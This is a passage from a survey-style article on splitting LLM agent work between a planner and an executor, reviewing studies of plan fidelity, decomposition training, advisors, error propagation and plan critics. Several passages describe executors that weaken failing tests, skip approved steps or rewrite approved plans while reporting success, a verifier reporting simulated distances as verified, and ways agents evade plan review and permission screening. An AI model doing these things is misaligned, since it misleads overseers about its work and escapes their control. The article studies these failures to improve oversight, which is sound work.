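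It also covers only what the plan states. In the original four-step plan for the invoice repair, "Convert the stored time to the customer's time zone" leaves open whether to change the stored value or a copy, and the tax report depends on that choice. The step "Run the export tests and repair anything the change broke" is so open that an executor could fix the code, rewrite the tax report or weaken a failing test, and claim that the user had approved it. A reviewer should pay the most attention to steps like that, and can ask for a limit such as "don't edit existing tests".

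Approval of a plan does not cover departures from it, and the safeguards against them vary by product. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, approving a plan in Claude Code ends the planning phase and sets the permissions for the rest of the work. The user can choose to review each edit, or let a second model screen the agent's actions and block those that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. These protections are useful, but an agent could skip the Los Angeles test without triggering any of them. Two people who approve the same plan can also get very different levels of oversight, depending on which option they pick.

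Comparing the plan with the action log afterwards fills part of this gap. The comparison needs to show whether every step happened, whether the steps happened in a sensible order, and what else the agent did. Checking for extra actions matters most for safety, but the checker in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* does not cover this, so an agent that carried out all four invoice steps and also deleted a folder would pass. Liu and colleagues' fidelity measure does count extra phases, but many of these are harmless. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini lost points mainly for running the project's existing tests, which is good practice.

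The comparison should use the version of the plan the person approved. In the same study of declared plans, the Sequential executor completed 100% of its planned steps on ALFWorld, partly because the scoring used the agent's revised plan whenever there was one. Under that scoring, an agent could replace every approved step and still score 100%.

There is some reason to automate these checks rather than rely on people to notice problems. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from what users expect. The failures they rated more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. These ratings are opinions rather than measured detection rates, but they fit the invoice example. A missing test is easy to overlook in a long log when the final message reports success.

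### Strict execution or freedom to depart

Restricting the executor to what the plan contains makes the plan worth reviewing, because the person who approves it knows roughly what will happen. Any mismatch between the plan and the log is then a fault. The drawback is that the executor will also carry out a bad plan to the end.

Liu and colleagues found cases where an agent did better without a plan. Their four models failed a total of 96 tasks with the plan but solved them without it, although only 31 of these held up once the researchers accounted for random variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test for the bug, and the model then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers add that the model may simply have memorized the fix from its training data.

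The study of declared plans gives a more direct comparison, since the model can revise its plan in Sequential mode but not in Predefined mode. On ALFWorld, Sequential did better with all three models, by 4 to 11 points. On SWE-bench, it did 2 points better with DeepSeek but 6 to 8 points worse with Qwen and Gemma. Being able to revise a plan helps only if the revisions improve it, which matters in a planner-executor split because an executor that rewrites the plan replaces the stronger model's judgement with its own.

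The robot experiment shows that an executor can follow a plan too closely as well as too loosely. After finding that the robot ignored its targets, *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* tried a design that made it depend on them. The robot's response to changes in its camera images fell to 27% of the original level, and its success rate dropped to 15%. It relied so heavily on the planned movement that it no longer used the images to correct itself. A gentler design kept 82% of the response to images while making the robot much more sensitive to the targets.

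For software agents, a good compromise is to follow the plan until something unexpected happens, then stop and revise it openly. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) applies this to video games. Its plan executor predicts the screen after each move, and if the real screen differs, it halts and records the mismatch. But the agent could bypass the executor and play the game directly, so the safeguard depended partly on the agent choosing to use it.

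The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) can call its planner again during the work if, for example, a failed test reveals a deeper problem. When the planner is the stronger model, this returns the decision to that model but requires another call. If the revised plan then goes straight to the executor, the user has approved only the original plan.

The executor's freedom should depend mainly on whether someone can undo the result. If it finds that the tax report reads the stored time, it can reasonably convert a copy instead and record why, because a reviewer will see the change before it takes effect. But it should ask before correcting and resending invoices that customers have already received.

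## Fitting the plan to the model that must carry it out

An executor may try to follow a plan but be unable to carry out its steps. In the invoice repair, a strong model could act on "make the export respect the customer's time zone", but a weaker one might need the plan to specify which function to change and which stored value to leave alone. The most capable planner won't necessarily include those details.

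The DCAS scores raise this possibility, because the 30B Qwen executor did better with Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans than with those of the more capable Opus 4.5. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus's plans may require reasoning that a model of this size can't do reliably, while Sonnet's may spell out more of the steps. They also suggest that Sonnet's style may suit Claude Code, which mostly runs models of Sonnet's class.

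They tested neither explanation, and the gap could also be due to chance. It is only 9 to 18 tasks out of 500, and Opus's own two settings differed by nine tasks. If the first explanation is right, a stronger executor should do at least as well with Opus's plans as with Sonnet's. If the second is right, Sonnet's lead should shrink in another harness. Better evidence on fit comes from experiments that train a planner for one executor.

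### Training a planner on what its solver can finish

In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) studied a system that infers a program from examples of its input and output. A decomposer proposes the next intermediate result, and a solver writes one line of program to produce it. The solver is a program synthesizer, not a language model reading a plan in prose. In the main experiments, it is a small neural network that writes only in a simple special-purpose language.

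One task is to turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The reference program subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them, so the first subgoal is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A decomposer trained to copy reference subgoals instead proposed [7, 0, 2, 3, −1]. Three of the five numbers are right, so this training penalizes the mistake only lightly. But no operation in the language can produce that list, because the two 1s in the input would have to become different numbers.

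The solver-aware method keeps the copying and adds a second training signal:

1. The decomposer produces two subgoals for the same point in the task, its most likely one and a random sample.
2. The solver, whose weights stay fixed, receives each subgoal in turn. The method records how probable the correct next line of program is under each.
3. If the sampled subgoal makes the correct line more probable, training makes the decomposer more likely to propose it. If it makes the line less probable, training does the opposite.

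In symbols:

```
reward(subgoal)  = log P(correct next line | input, subgoal)
size of update   ∝ reward(sampled subgoal) − reward(most likely subgoal)
```

This reward doesn't use the reference subgoal, so a subgoal can differ from the reference and still score well. But copying is still necessary, because without it the decomposer began producing meaningless subgoals and the system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks.

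The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over five training runs. The last column gives the solver the reference subgoals themselves.

| Tasks | Decomposer trained by copying | Solver-aware decomposer | Reference subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder (lists) | 66.5 | 73.6 | 94.7 |
| Deepcoder, longer programs than in training | 33.3 | 40.7 | 79.8 |
| Lambdabeam (lists, richer language) | 58.5 | 64.9 | 89.6 |
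| Lambdabeam, longer programs than in training | 28.5 | 32.5 | 51.3 |
| Independent list tasks | 33.0 | 42.3 | Not reported |
| Robustfill (text) | 94.1 | 94.1 | Not reported |

The independent set has 129 tasks from a benchmark designed to study how people learn rules. The solver-aware system's score on it had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across training runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The four gains on Deepcoder and Lambdabeam are statistically significant.

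On single Deepcoder steps, the solver-aware decomposer matched the reference subgoal 31.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the copying decomposer. Yet the solver wrote the correct next line 87.2% of the time with the solver-aware decomposer's subgoals, compared with 73.0% with the copying decomposer's.

Zenkner and colleagues conclude that the quality of a decomposition depends on the solver. The last column of the table suggests a narrower reading, because the solver did much better with perfect reference subgoals than with either decomposer's. The reference plans therefore mostly suited this solver. Performance dropped when the decomposers copied those plans imperfectly, and solver-aware training seems to help mainly by making the decomposer deviate in ways the solver can handle. However, the solver failed with the reference subgoals on some tasks that the solver-aware system solved,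 on average about 63 of 2,000 on Deepcoder and 110 of 2,000 on Lambdabeam.

The Robustfill results support this account. Robustfill tasks fix the order of the steps, so the decomposer has no alternative subgoals to choose from, and the extra training made no difference there, as Zenkner and colleagues predicted.

Llama-3.1-8B, used as both decomposer and solver, solved 69 of 200 Deepcoder tasks after solver-aware training and 61 after the same amount of extra copying. This was a single training run, and the difference is small enough to be chance. The method also needs known correct programs to train on, and a new solver requires a new decomposer.

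### Rewarding a plan for what it adds

The same idea works with plans in ordinary language. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained planners with a method named TraceLift, which measures how much each plan helps a fixed executor. The reward has two halves:

```
uplift = success rate with the plan − success rate without it
reward = 0.5 × success + 0.5 × quality × uplift
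```

Success means the executor's answer passes the tests, and quality is a separate model's rating of the plan's reasoning. If the executor solves a problem in one of three tries without the plan and in all three with it, the uplift is 0.67. If the plan makes the executor do worse, the uplift is negative, and a higher quality rating increases the penalty.

With Qwen2.5-7B models as both planner and executor, the average score on four coding benchmarks was 52.3% when the reward counted only success. Adding the quality rating without the uplift lowered the score to 51.6%, while the full reward raised it to 54.9%. A plan can therefore read well without helping the executor. The size of the effect depends on the settings, since the score fell to 53.2% when Han and colleagues used five tries to measure uplift instead of three.

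The gain doesn't come from longer plans, since plans from the full method averaged 136 tokens near the end of training, compared with 166 for the success-only method.

Yang, Long and Chang (2026), in *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, trained the planner and executor together, again starting from Qwen2.5-7B. One example shows the kind of mismatch they wanted to remove. A user asks to add migraines to a medical profile and supplies a username and the password "zxcvbn". The untrained planner tells the executor to update the profile with the new symptom. The executor calls the right tool with the right username but invents the password "password123", so the call fails. After joint training, the planner names the tool and includes the password in the subtask.

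They also tested what happens when only one side adapts. BFCL and API-Bank both measure whether a model calls software tools correctly:

| Setup | BFCL | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Planner trained, executor frozen | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Executor trained, planner frozen | 53.3% | 73.0% |
| Both trained together | 61.1% | 75.5% |
| Trained executor, no planner | 59.2% | 73.4% |

When either the planner or the executor was frozen, the pair did worse than a trained executor with no planner. A jointly trained planner added only about two points on each benchmark, so most of the benefit on these tasks came from a better executor.

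Using one model in both roles doesn't guarantee a good fit. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how often planner and executor disagreed about the current state of a task. When both worked from screenshots, they disagreed 26.5% of the time with Claude Opus 5 in both roles and 41.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol in both. Replacing the screenshots with structured text lowered the rates to 9.6% and 2.5%, so much of the disagreement came from reading images.

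Random variation in the models' output doesn't explain the rest. In a test on 300 fixed observations, Opus's two roles disagreed 22.8 percentage points more often than repeated samples from the same role did. Even among cases with perfect adherence to the subgoals, 82.9% contained a mismatch.

### Advice learned from an executor's failures

A planner can also adapt to an executor by learning what it usually gets wrong. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trains a small advisor this way and leaves the executor unchanged. Unlike the advisors that step in during the work, this one reads only the task and gives its advice before the executor starts. The method has five stages:

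1. The executor attempts a set of training tasks with known answers. A strong model describes each failure, and the descriptions become a fixed list of strategies and specific instructions, known as directives.
2. The executor attempts every task again under each strategy, which shows the strategy that works best for that task.
3. A teacher, made up of a language model and some fixed rules, sees the correct answers and all the runs. It fills in the advice that would have helped, mostly by choosing from the lists.
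4. The small advisor learns to predict this advice from the task alone.
5. At test time, the system adds the advisor's choices to the executor's prompt.

The fixed lists limit answer leakage. The teacher has access to the answers, but it can't write them into a directive whose wording is already fixed.

Very different kinds of advice worked for a small executor and a large one. The small one was Qwen3-4B, which was tested on WebShop, a simulated shopping website. It could search and click, but it often failed to select options such as size and colour. These missed options accounted for 69% of the points lost on the training tasks where even the best strategy fell short. Telling the model to inspect all the option buttons and click every required one didn't help, and telling it to verify the product type made its results worse. Telling it to click the size button labelled "xx-large" before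 buying, with similarly concrete instructions for the other options, added 8.9 points on a 100-point scale.

On 500 test tasks, the trained advisor raised the average score from 54.6 to 63.4 and the share of perfect purchases from 3.8% to 23.2%. Most of that improvement didn't need a trained advisor. The option instructions alone raised the share of perfect purchases to 19.4%, and a simple text-matching rule can find the required options because the shopping request states them.

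The large executor was a financial research agent from the company Samaya, built on a frontier model. An advisor with eight billion parameters raised its score on 220 research questions from 52.9% to 56.6%. The general directives, such as covering every company named in the question, mattered most here. On a validation set, the teacher's advice raised coverage of the essential points from 63.0% to 69.3%. Removing the directives eliminated that gain, leaving coverage at 62.6%.

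Koyluoglu suggests that a small executor can't judge when a general instruction applies, while a stronger one can. That is plausible, but the two executors did different work, and financial research may benefit from general advice whichever model does it. Testing both executors with both kinds of advice on the same tasks would show whether the model or the type of work explains the results. Each result also comes from a single evaluation run, and Koyluoglu works for the company whose agent improved.

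A third test shows why concrete advice isn't always possible. On BIRD, a set of questions that the executor must turn into database queries, the advisor raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 40.0% to 43.1%. Rerunning each question with the strategy that had worked best in hindsight gained 11.3 points. The executor mostly needed help choosing the right tables and columns, but the advisor had to guess at these because it never saw how the database was organized.

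### A small model that advises a larger one

The financial advisor was already much smaller than a frontier model, which reverses the usual split. The method in *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is also built on this reversal, with a small open model writing advice for each task and a larger model using it to produce the answer. The answer's score is the reward for training the small model by reinforcement learning. The larger model's weights never change, so the method works with models that companies sell only as a service.

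To save money, Asawa and colleagues trained each advisor with a cheap executor and then paired it with a more expensive one:

| Task and measure | Executor used in training | Alone | With advisor | Stronger executor | Alone | With advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 76.8% | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translating Kalamang, similarity to a reference | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
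| Software repairs, steps per task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |

The tax result is striking but rests on only 25 test problems, so GPT-5.2's gain of 18.4 points amounts to fewer than five problems. The advisor for this task reviewed a first attempt, which the executor then revised. The second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain, because an untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy to 52.0%.

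On the software repairs, the advisor reduced the number of steps without lowering the success rate. Gemini 3 Pro took 17% fewer steps. The paper's summary lists its reduction as 24.6%, but that figure is Flash's.

Training also made the advice more concrete. For one bug, the untrained advisor wrote a four-part plan with a sample fix, much of it general. The trained advisor wrote two sentences and a command that searches the code for "statistics". The untrained advisor had cut Flash's steps even further, to 13.7, but lowered its success rate from 61.2% to 52.6%.

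A small model can help a stronger one by advising it if the small model has learned something specific that the stronger model doesn't know or tends to overlook. On a test of Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, the advice helped GPT-4o mini far more than GPT-5, which was already close to the human score of 51.6. A trained advisor gave no significant improvement on MATH-500, where the executor already knew the relevant mathematics.

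An advisor can also help just by picking out the relevant fact. In one test, GPT-4o mini wrote reviews for 100 people, each with a preferred length. It scored 0.62 out of 1 without a list of their preferences and 0.63 with the list in its prompt. With a trained advisor that gave guidance for one person at a time, it scored 0.85.

It is less clear how well such advice transfers to another executor. Asawa and colleagues say that an advisor helps most with the model it was trained with. The Kalamang scores fit this claim, but the tax scores don't, because GPT-5.2 gained more than GPT-4.1 mini, the model the advisor was trained with.

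If the executor's weights are available, training the executor itself seems to work better than training an advisor for it. On Kalamang, direct training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 31.2 to 42.4, while training a three-billion-parameter advisor raised it to 39.0, about 70% of that gain.

### Training the executor to plan for itself

Thangarajah and colleagues tried directly training the 30B Qwen model that served as the executor in their planning experiment. They had GLM-4.7, a stronger open model, plan and carry out bug repairs in Claude Code, and kept the 576 runs that produced a correct repair. The bugs came from a collection screened to exclude the SWE-bench Verified tasks. They trained one copy of the Qwen model on only the planning phases of these runs and another on both the planning and the repairs.

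| Qwen executor | Without a plan | With its own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Trained on planning only | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Trained on planning and repairs | 52.8% | 55.8% |

The best of these scores, 55.8%, is ten tasks out of 500 below the untrained executor's score with Sonnet's plans. That difference could be due to chance, so training replaced most or all of the benefit of an outside planner in this harness.

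It is less clear that the executor learned to plan. The copy trained only on planning gained 11 points even when it wrote no plan. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute this to "implicit planning", meaning habits such as how to divide the work and when to stop exploring. A simpler explanation may be that the model mainly learned to explore code with Claude Code's tools. The 576 planning phases supplied 14,162 training samples, about 25 turns each, and most of those turns were presumably searches and file reading.

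The results in other harnesses fit that description. The table compares the untrained model with the copy trained on planning and repairs:

| Harness | Gain without a plan | Gain when both write their own plans |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, same version as in training | 10.0 points | 7.6 points |
| OpenCode | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |
| mini-swe-agent | 3.8 points | 5.2 points |

Thangarajah and colleagues present the training as teaching a planning skill that transfers. All the gains are positive, so some of the skill probably does transfer, but much of the improvement is specific to Claude Code. On a newer version of Claude Code, the trained model did slightly better still, scoring 57.2% with its own plans. They didn't run the untrained model on that version, so the gain there is unknown.

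The experiment also lacks a copy of the model trained only on the repairs. Such a copy might have improved just as much from seeing successful work on similar bugs, which would mean the planning data added nothing. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

### Whether two models are needed

Training still requires a stronger model, but only for a single round of preparation instead of on every new task. GLM-4.7 had to plan and carry out repairs for hundreds of bugs. This is distillation, and it makes sense for an organization that runs an open model on a steady supply of similar work in one harness. It doesn't suit someone whose executor is a closed model, and a team that often changes harness might lose much of the benefit. Keeping an outside planner also lets a team switch to a better one as soon as it appears.

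The two approaches might also work together, but nobody has given Sonnet's plans to the trained executor. If the plans raised its score well above 55.8%, they would be adding something the training hadn't, such as a better diagnosis of each bug. If the score stayed the same, the plans wouldn't be worth paying for.

For some tasks, a separate executor adds nothing. After TraceLift training, Han and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B planner scored 69.2% on four sets of maths problems when it passed its reasoning to the executor, and 70.2% when it finished the answers itself. The two models were the same size and from the same family, so the handover added no ability and did not lower the price.

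A single model may still need training before it benefits from dividing a problem. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write subproblems, solve them in order and then answer the original question. Before training, Qwen3-4B averaged 40.2% with this method on four sets of competition problems and 42.7% when it reasoned step by step. The added structure hurt its performance, as the programs for Time-MQA had done with executors that could already answer the questions.

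After training on both dividing problems and solving them, the model scored 46.1%. Liang and colleagues report that this was 8.6 points higher than a copy trained to reason step by step, but step-by-step training had lowered the copy's score to 37.5%. The gain over the original model reasoning step by step was 3.4 points. In a longer round of training on harder problems, where step-by-step training also helped, the model trained to divide problems scored 1.4 points higher than the one trained to reason step by step.

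The training also had to require at least three subproblems per question. Without that rule, the model stopped writing useful subproblems and went back to solving the question directly.

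## How a planner's errors spread and what stops them

An executor that follows its plan also carries out the planner's mistakes. Because later steps build on earlier ones, one wrong line in a plan can affect everything after it, and the error may not become visible until many steps later.

### Five routes from the plan to the result

In the invoice repair, a planner could go wrong in at least five ways:

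| Route | The planner's mistake | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | It takes the complaint to be about the payment due date | The executor changes how due dates work, and every step succeeds |
| Dropped constraint | It leaves out the request not to touch invoices already sent | The executor exports the old invoices again with new dates |
| False assumption | It assumes that every customer record has a time zone | Older records have none, so the executor fills in a default |
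| Missing dependency | It puts the tests before the step that adds a Los Angeles customer to the test data | The test fails for a reason unrelated to the fix |
| Correct parts that combine wrongly | It has one subtask convert the date in the export module and another convert it in the invoice template | Each part passes its own test, but together they convert the date twice |

The double conversion moves an invoice issued at 3 a.m. in California to the previous day, but the planned test at 02:00 UTC still passes. Of the five mistakes, only the missing dependency is likely to cause an early error message.

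Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, measured how often models make several of these mistakes. Twelve models each wrote complete plans for 1,109 tasks before taking any action, and a language model graded the plans. One plan can contain several kinds of error. The table gives the percentage of plans with each kind for four of the models:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-30B |
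|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Incomplete plan | 2.9 | 4.5 | 33.5 | 26.3 |
| Violated constraint | 16.4 | 24.4 | 43.7 | 50.0 |
| Faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite | 6.3 | 11.4 | 36.4 | 38.1 |
| Misused tool | 2.3 | 3.2 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Invented fact | 3.8 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 32.8 |
| Correct plans | 74.5 | 64.1 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

Violating constraints was the most common error for 11 of the 12 models. It also declined less than most other errors as the models improved. GPT-5 invented facts and left plans incomplete about 90% less often than Qwen3-VL-30B, but violated constraints only 67% less often. These models are about a year old, so the exact rates are out of date. The benchmark has no category for parts that are correct on their own but don't work together, because the graders saw plans, not finished work.

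False assumptions often begin with missing information. Another part of the benchmark consisted of impossible tasks that models should decline. GPT-5 declined 80% of the tasks whose requirements contradicted each other, but only 40% of those that lacked essential information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 72% and 19%, respectively. A planner that doesn't decline has to fill the gap with a guess, and the executor can't distinguish that guess from a fact unless the planner labels it as a guess.

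### Faults that software can catch

Ordinary code can reject some bad plans before the executor starts. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that runs 11 such checks without calling a model. Nine apply to every plan. They check for an unreadable format, an unacceptable length, duplicate subtasks, a missing final step, nonexistent tools and missing completion conditions. They also reject any step that refers to itself, a later step or a step that doesn't exist. The other two apply only to arithmetic questions.

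These checks work well on damaged plans. *Alpha* (2026), a test of robots controlled by language models, deleted required fields from the planner's output or cut it short. The format check caught the damage and substituted an empty plan, so the robot stayed still.

Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes writing the plan as a graph that shows which earlier steps each step depends on. The software starts a step only when those earlier steps have finished, and it checks each output against a written contract. In an ordinary agent, the order of the steps exists only in the text the model is reading, so nothing prevents the model from testing a change before making it.

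Wei's design has not been built or tested, and it protects only the dependencies the planner declares. If the planner doesn't link the invoice test to the step that adds the Los Angeles customer, the software may start both at once. An undeclared dependency could therefore do more harm in a graph than in a list, where the steps might run in the right order anyway.

Software also has trouble with steps that are each valid but don't fit together. Afoud and Wu give an example in which the agent must identify the son of an Italian navigator. The navigator explored the east coast of a continent for England, and the question identifies the continent only as the one where a man named Ignacio Esparza was born. The correct answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent's plan went like this:

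1. Find the region where Esparza was born. The agent correctly found Guadalajara, in Mexico.
2. Find the navigator father of the person whose name is associated with that region. The agent answered Giovanni Battista Caviglia, which is wrong.
3. Find the explorer of the east coast of "the region" found in step 2. The agent answered James Cook.
4. Find the navigator with that name. The agent searched until it ran out of steps.

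The plan passed all the checks, and so did the first three answers, because each was a name of the right type that appeared in a source. But step 3 needed a region as input, and step 2 had supplied a person. Afoud and Wu suggest checking that each step's output is the type of thing the next step needs, which would have stopped the run at step 3. They haven't built this check yet, and it wouldn't catch the wrong person being passed to a step that expects a person.

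A misread goal or a false assumption can satisfy every one of these checks, since the plan may be perfectly well formed.

### Extra executors can't repair a shared plan

A simple model separates the planner's errors from the executor's. Suppose that the plan is right 90% of the time, that the work takes ten steps and that the executor gets each step right 98% of the time:

```
success = P(right plan) × P(right step)^10
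        = 0.9 × 0.98^10
        ≈ 0.74
```

Different improvements then have these effects:

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| The planner is right 95% of the time | 0.78 |
| The planner is always right | 0.82 |
| Three executors vote on every step | 0.89 |
| The executor never makes a mistake | 0.90 |

With these numbers, voting helps more than a perfect planner would, because the ten steps together go wrong more often than the plan. But no improvement in execution can raise success above 0.90. If the plan mistakenly calls for changing the due date, all three executors will vote to change it. Repeating the whole job has the same limit unless the planner writes a new plan for each attempt and doesn't repeat its mistake.

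Longer jobs gain more from voting. With 50 steps, the success rate falls to 0.33. Voting raises it to 0.85 but still cannot raise it above 0.90.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is often unrealistic. Three copies of one model may misread an instruction in the same way. If half of each executor's errors were shared by all three, voting on the ten-step job would raise success only to 0.81. Difficult tasks are also likely to produce worse plans and more mistakes in the steps. Finally, the calculation assumes that a wrong plan always fails, although an executor can sometimes correct one.

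Deliberate attacks also do more harm when they corrupt the planner than when they corrupt the executor, according to PEAR, a benchmark for attacks on planner-executor systems.

### Errors that a stronger planner may leave in place

A better planner raises the 0.90 limit, but perhaps not equally for every kind of error. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 11 open models 1,040 questions about formally defined planning problems. Two separate abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers best:

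- Operational reasoning covers single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change.
- Structural enumeration covers the whole range of possibilities, such as which situations can ever arise and which intermediate points every successful route must pass through.

In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is the product of two probabilities, one for each ability. If a model has a 90% chance on the first and a 30% chance on the second, it answers correctly 27% of the time. Raising the first to 100% would increase that only to 30%.

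Operational reasoning improved as models grew and reasoned for longer, while structural enumeration barely changed. The hardest questions were about which actions could ever become possible. Models answered 2.9% of these correctly when they had to produce the answer. With multiple-choice options, accuracy was about 63 percentage points higher. Guessing explains some of that difference, but the models seem much better at recognizing a correct answer to these questions than at producing one.

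In the invoice repair, checking that a time-zone conversion is valid resembles the first ability, while working out everything that a change to the stored time could affect is closer to the second. A larger planner might therefore write better steps and still miss the tax report.

Giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete, correct list of the reachable situations raised its accuracy on one type of question from 56.9% to 70.0%. When it had to write its own program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mainly because it described the problem incorrectly in the code. Across the whole benchmark, the answer was right whenever the program's list was right. For code, this favours using a search tool to list every place that reads the stored time instead of asking the planner to think of them.

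The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the strongest planners of late 2026 may not share this weakness. The study is still a reason to test planners for it.

### Whether the executor notices a bad plan

An executor could stop a planner's error by recognizing it, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the small models correctly answered only 6% of the questions the planner got wrong.

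Huang and colleagues also gave two models a false list of reachable situations that supported a wrong answer. Compared with having no list, this lowered accuracy by 22.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 28.5 points for Gemma-4-12B. The gain from a complete, correct list was smaller, at 13 to 15 points.

A plausible bad plan may do more damage than an obviously bad one. Henry Sauphar tested this with planners weaker than the executor, the reverse of the usual split. Six copies of Qwen 3.5 9B each planned an answer from a different perspective, then criticized and rewrote the plan until they had nothing to add. Gemini Flash 3 did its own analysis, then read the six plans and wrote the answer. On 25 analytical questions, judge models preferred the answers written with plans for coverage 74% to 76% of the time, and accuracy didn't fall. Without the rewriting, the plans made the substance of the answers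 worse.

Sauphar then tried smaller planners. The smaller the planner, the less its plans improved coverage. Plans from a 2B-parameter model significantly lowered accuracy, but plans from a 0.8B-parameter model didn't. Sauphar attributes this to Gemini filtering out the 0.8B model's plans because they were visibly poor, while the 2B model's plans were convincing enough to use.

This result comes from only 25 questions, so the experiment needs repeating. Another explanation may be that the smallest model's plans contained too little to mislead the executor. Checking which claims from each plan reached the answers would help distinguish the two explanations. If Sauphar is right, the usual split between a strong planner and a weaker executor is more exposed to this problem, because the planner's mistakes will usually look plausible and the executor has less knowledge to question them.

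None of these experiments plants a mistake in a written plan and counts how often the executor reports it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) comes close, but it plants the error in the execution, replacing one value in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. The agent can detect the change only from the result. A direct test would take plans that work, add one mistake of each kind and record how often the executor objects. It would also have to count objections to the unaltered plans, because an executor that objects to everything would catch every planted error but be useless.

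In failed runs, agents often overlook or ignore evidence of the original error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the causes of 95 failures in multi-agent systems. Where they could measure it, the original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on that evidence in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

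These figures don't measure how often agents catch errors in general, because a sample of failures would leave out runs in which an agent caught the error and recovered. Claude also did all the labelling, without a systematic human check. But the study suggests that a reviewer should look first at the observations the working agents ignored.

### A second look at the plan

A system can have another model criticize the plan before work starts, instead of relying on the executor to handle the planner's errors. Sun and colleagues tested this on 200 tasks from τ²-bench and 200 from ToolSandbox, which scores how closely an agent's actions match a reference. Each of three models attempted the tasks without a plan, with its own plan, and with that plan revised after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro.

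| Test | Model | No plan | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox (out of 100) | GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| | Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench (out of 1) | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| | Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The revised plan did best in all six comparisons, but plan grades improved much more than task scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on τ²-bench, the share of plans graded correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, while the task score rose by only 0.07. The critic also seems to have had reference information about the tasks and instructions not to reveal it, so a critic without that information might achieve less.

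Planners can also improve their own plans by reviewing them against a list of error types. When six open models reviewed complete plans using the benchmark's list, the share of correct plans rose by 12.7 to 29.3 points, compared with changes of −4.7 to +6.7 points without the list. The graders used the same error types, which probably inflates the gains, but adding such a list to a planner's prompt is easy to try. The same kind of self-review usually made results worse when a model was choosing only its next step.

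Afoud and Wu's pilot shows the risk of relying on weak critics. It used Llama 3.1 8B in every role, so it didn't test a split between a stronger and a weaker model. The test used five questions like the one about Sebastian Cabot. With the automatic checks, 1 of the 12 runs that carried out a plan gave the right answer, compared with 12 of the 15 that handled the question as a single task. Without the checks, the agent answered none of the questions, whether it planned or not.

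Five questions are far too few to show that planning does harm in general. Ten of the 27 runs repeated an earlier run with the same setup, and Afoud and Wu report that these repeats came out identical. But one setup tried each question twice and succeeded in only one of its ten runs, which is hard to reconcile with identical repeats. The agent also had only 12 steps for four subtasks, an average of three each, which is enough to search, read and answer but not to search again.

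The judge, which was the same Llama model, rejected all five plans it saw. Its usual reason was that the plan didn't guarantee that one thing was the same as another. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so no rewrite could have passed. After the rejections, the agent worked without a plan and answered four of the five questions correctly, so the judge improved the results here only by turning planning off.

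Across the pilot, the code-based checks led to eight corrections and the judges led to one, in a case where the agent had submitted a literal placeholder as its answer. Afoud and Wu later caught the same mistake with three lines of code. They recommend using a model as judge while developing a system, writing code to catch the mistakes it keeps finding, and then using the model only for questions of meaning.

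### Planning less far ahead

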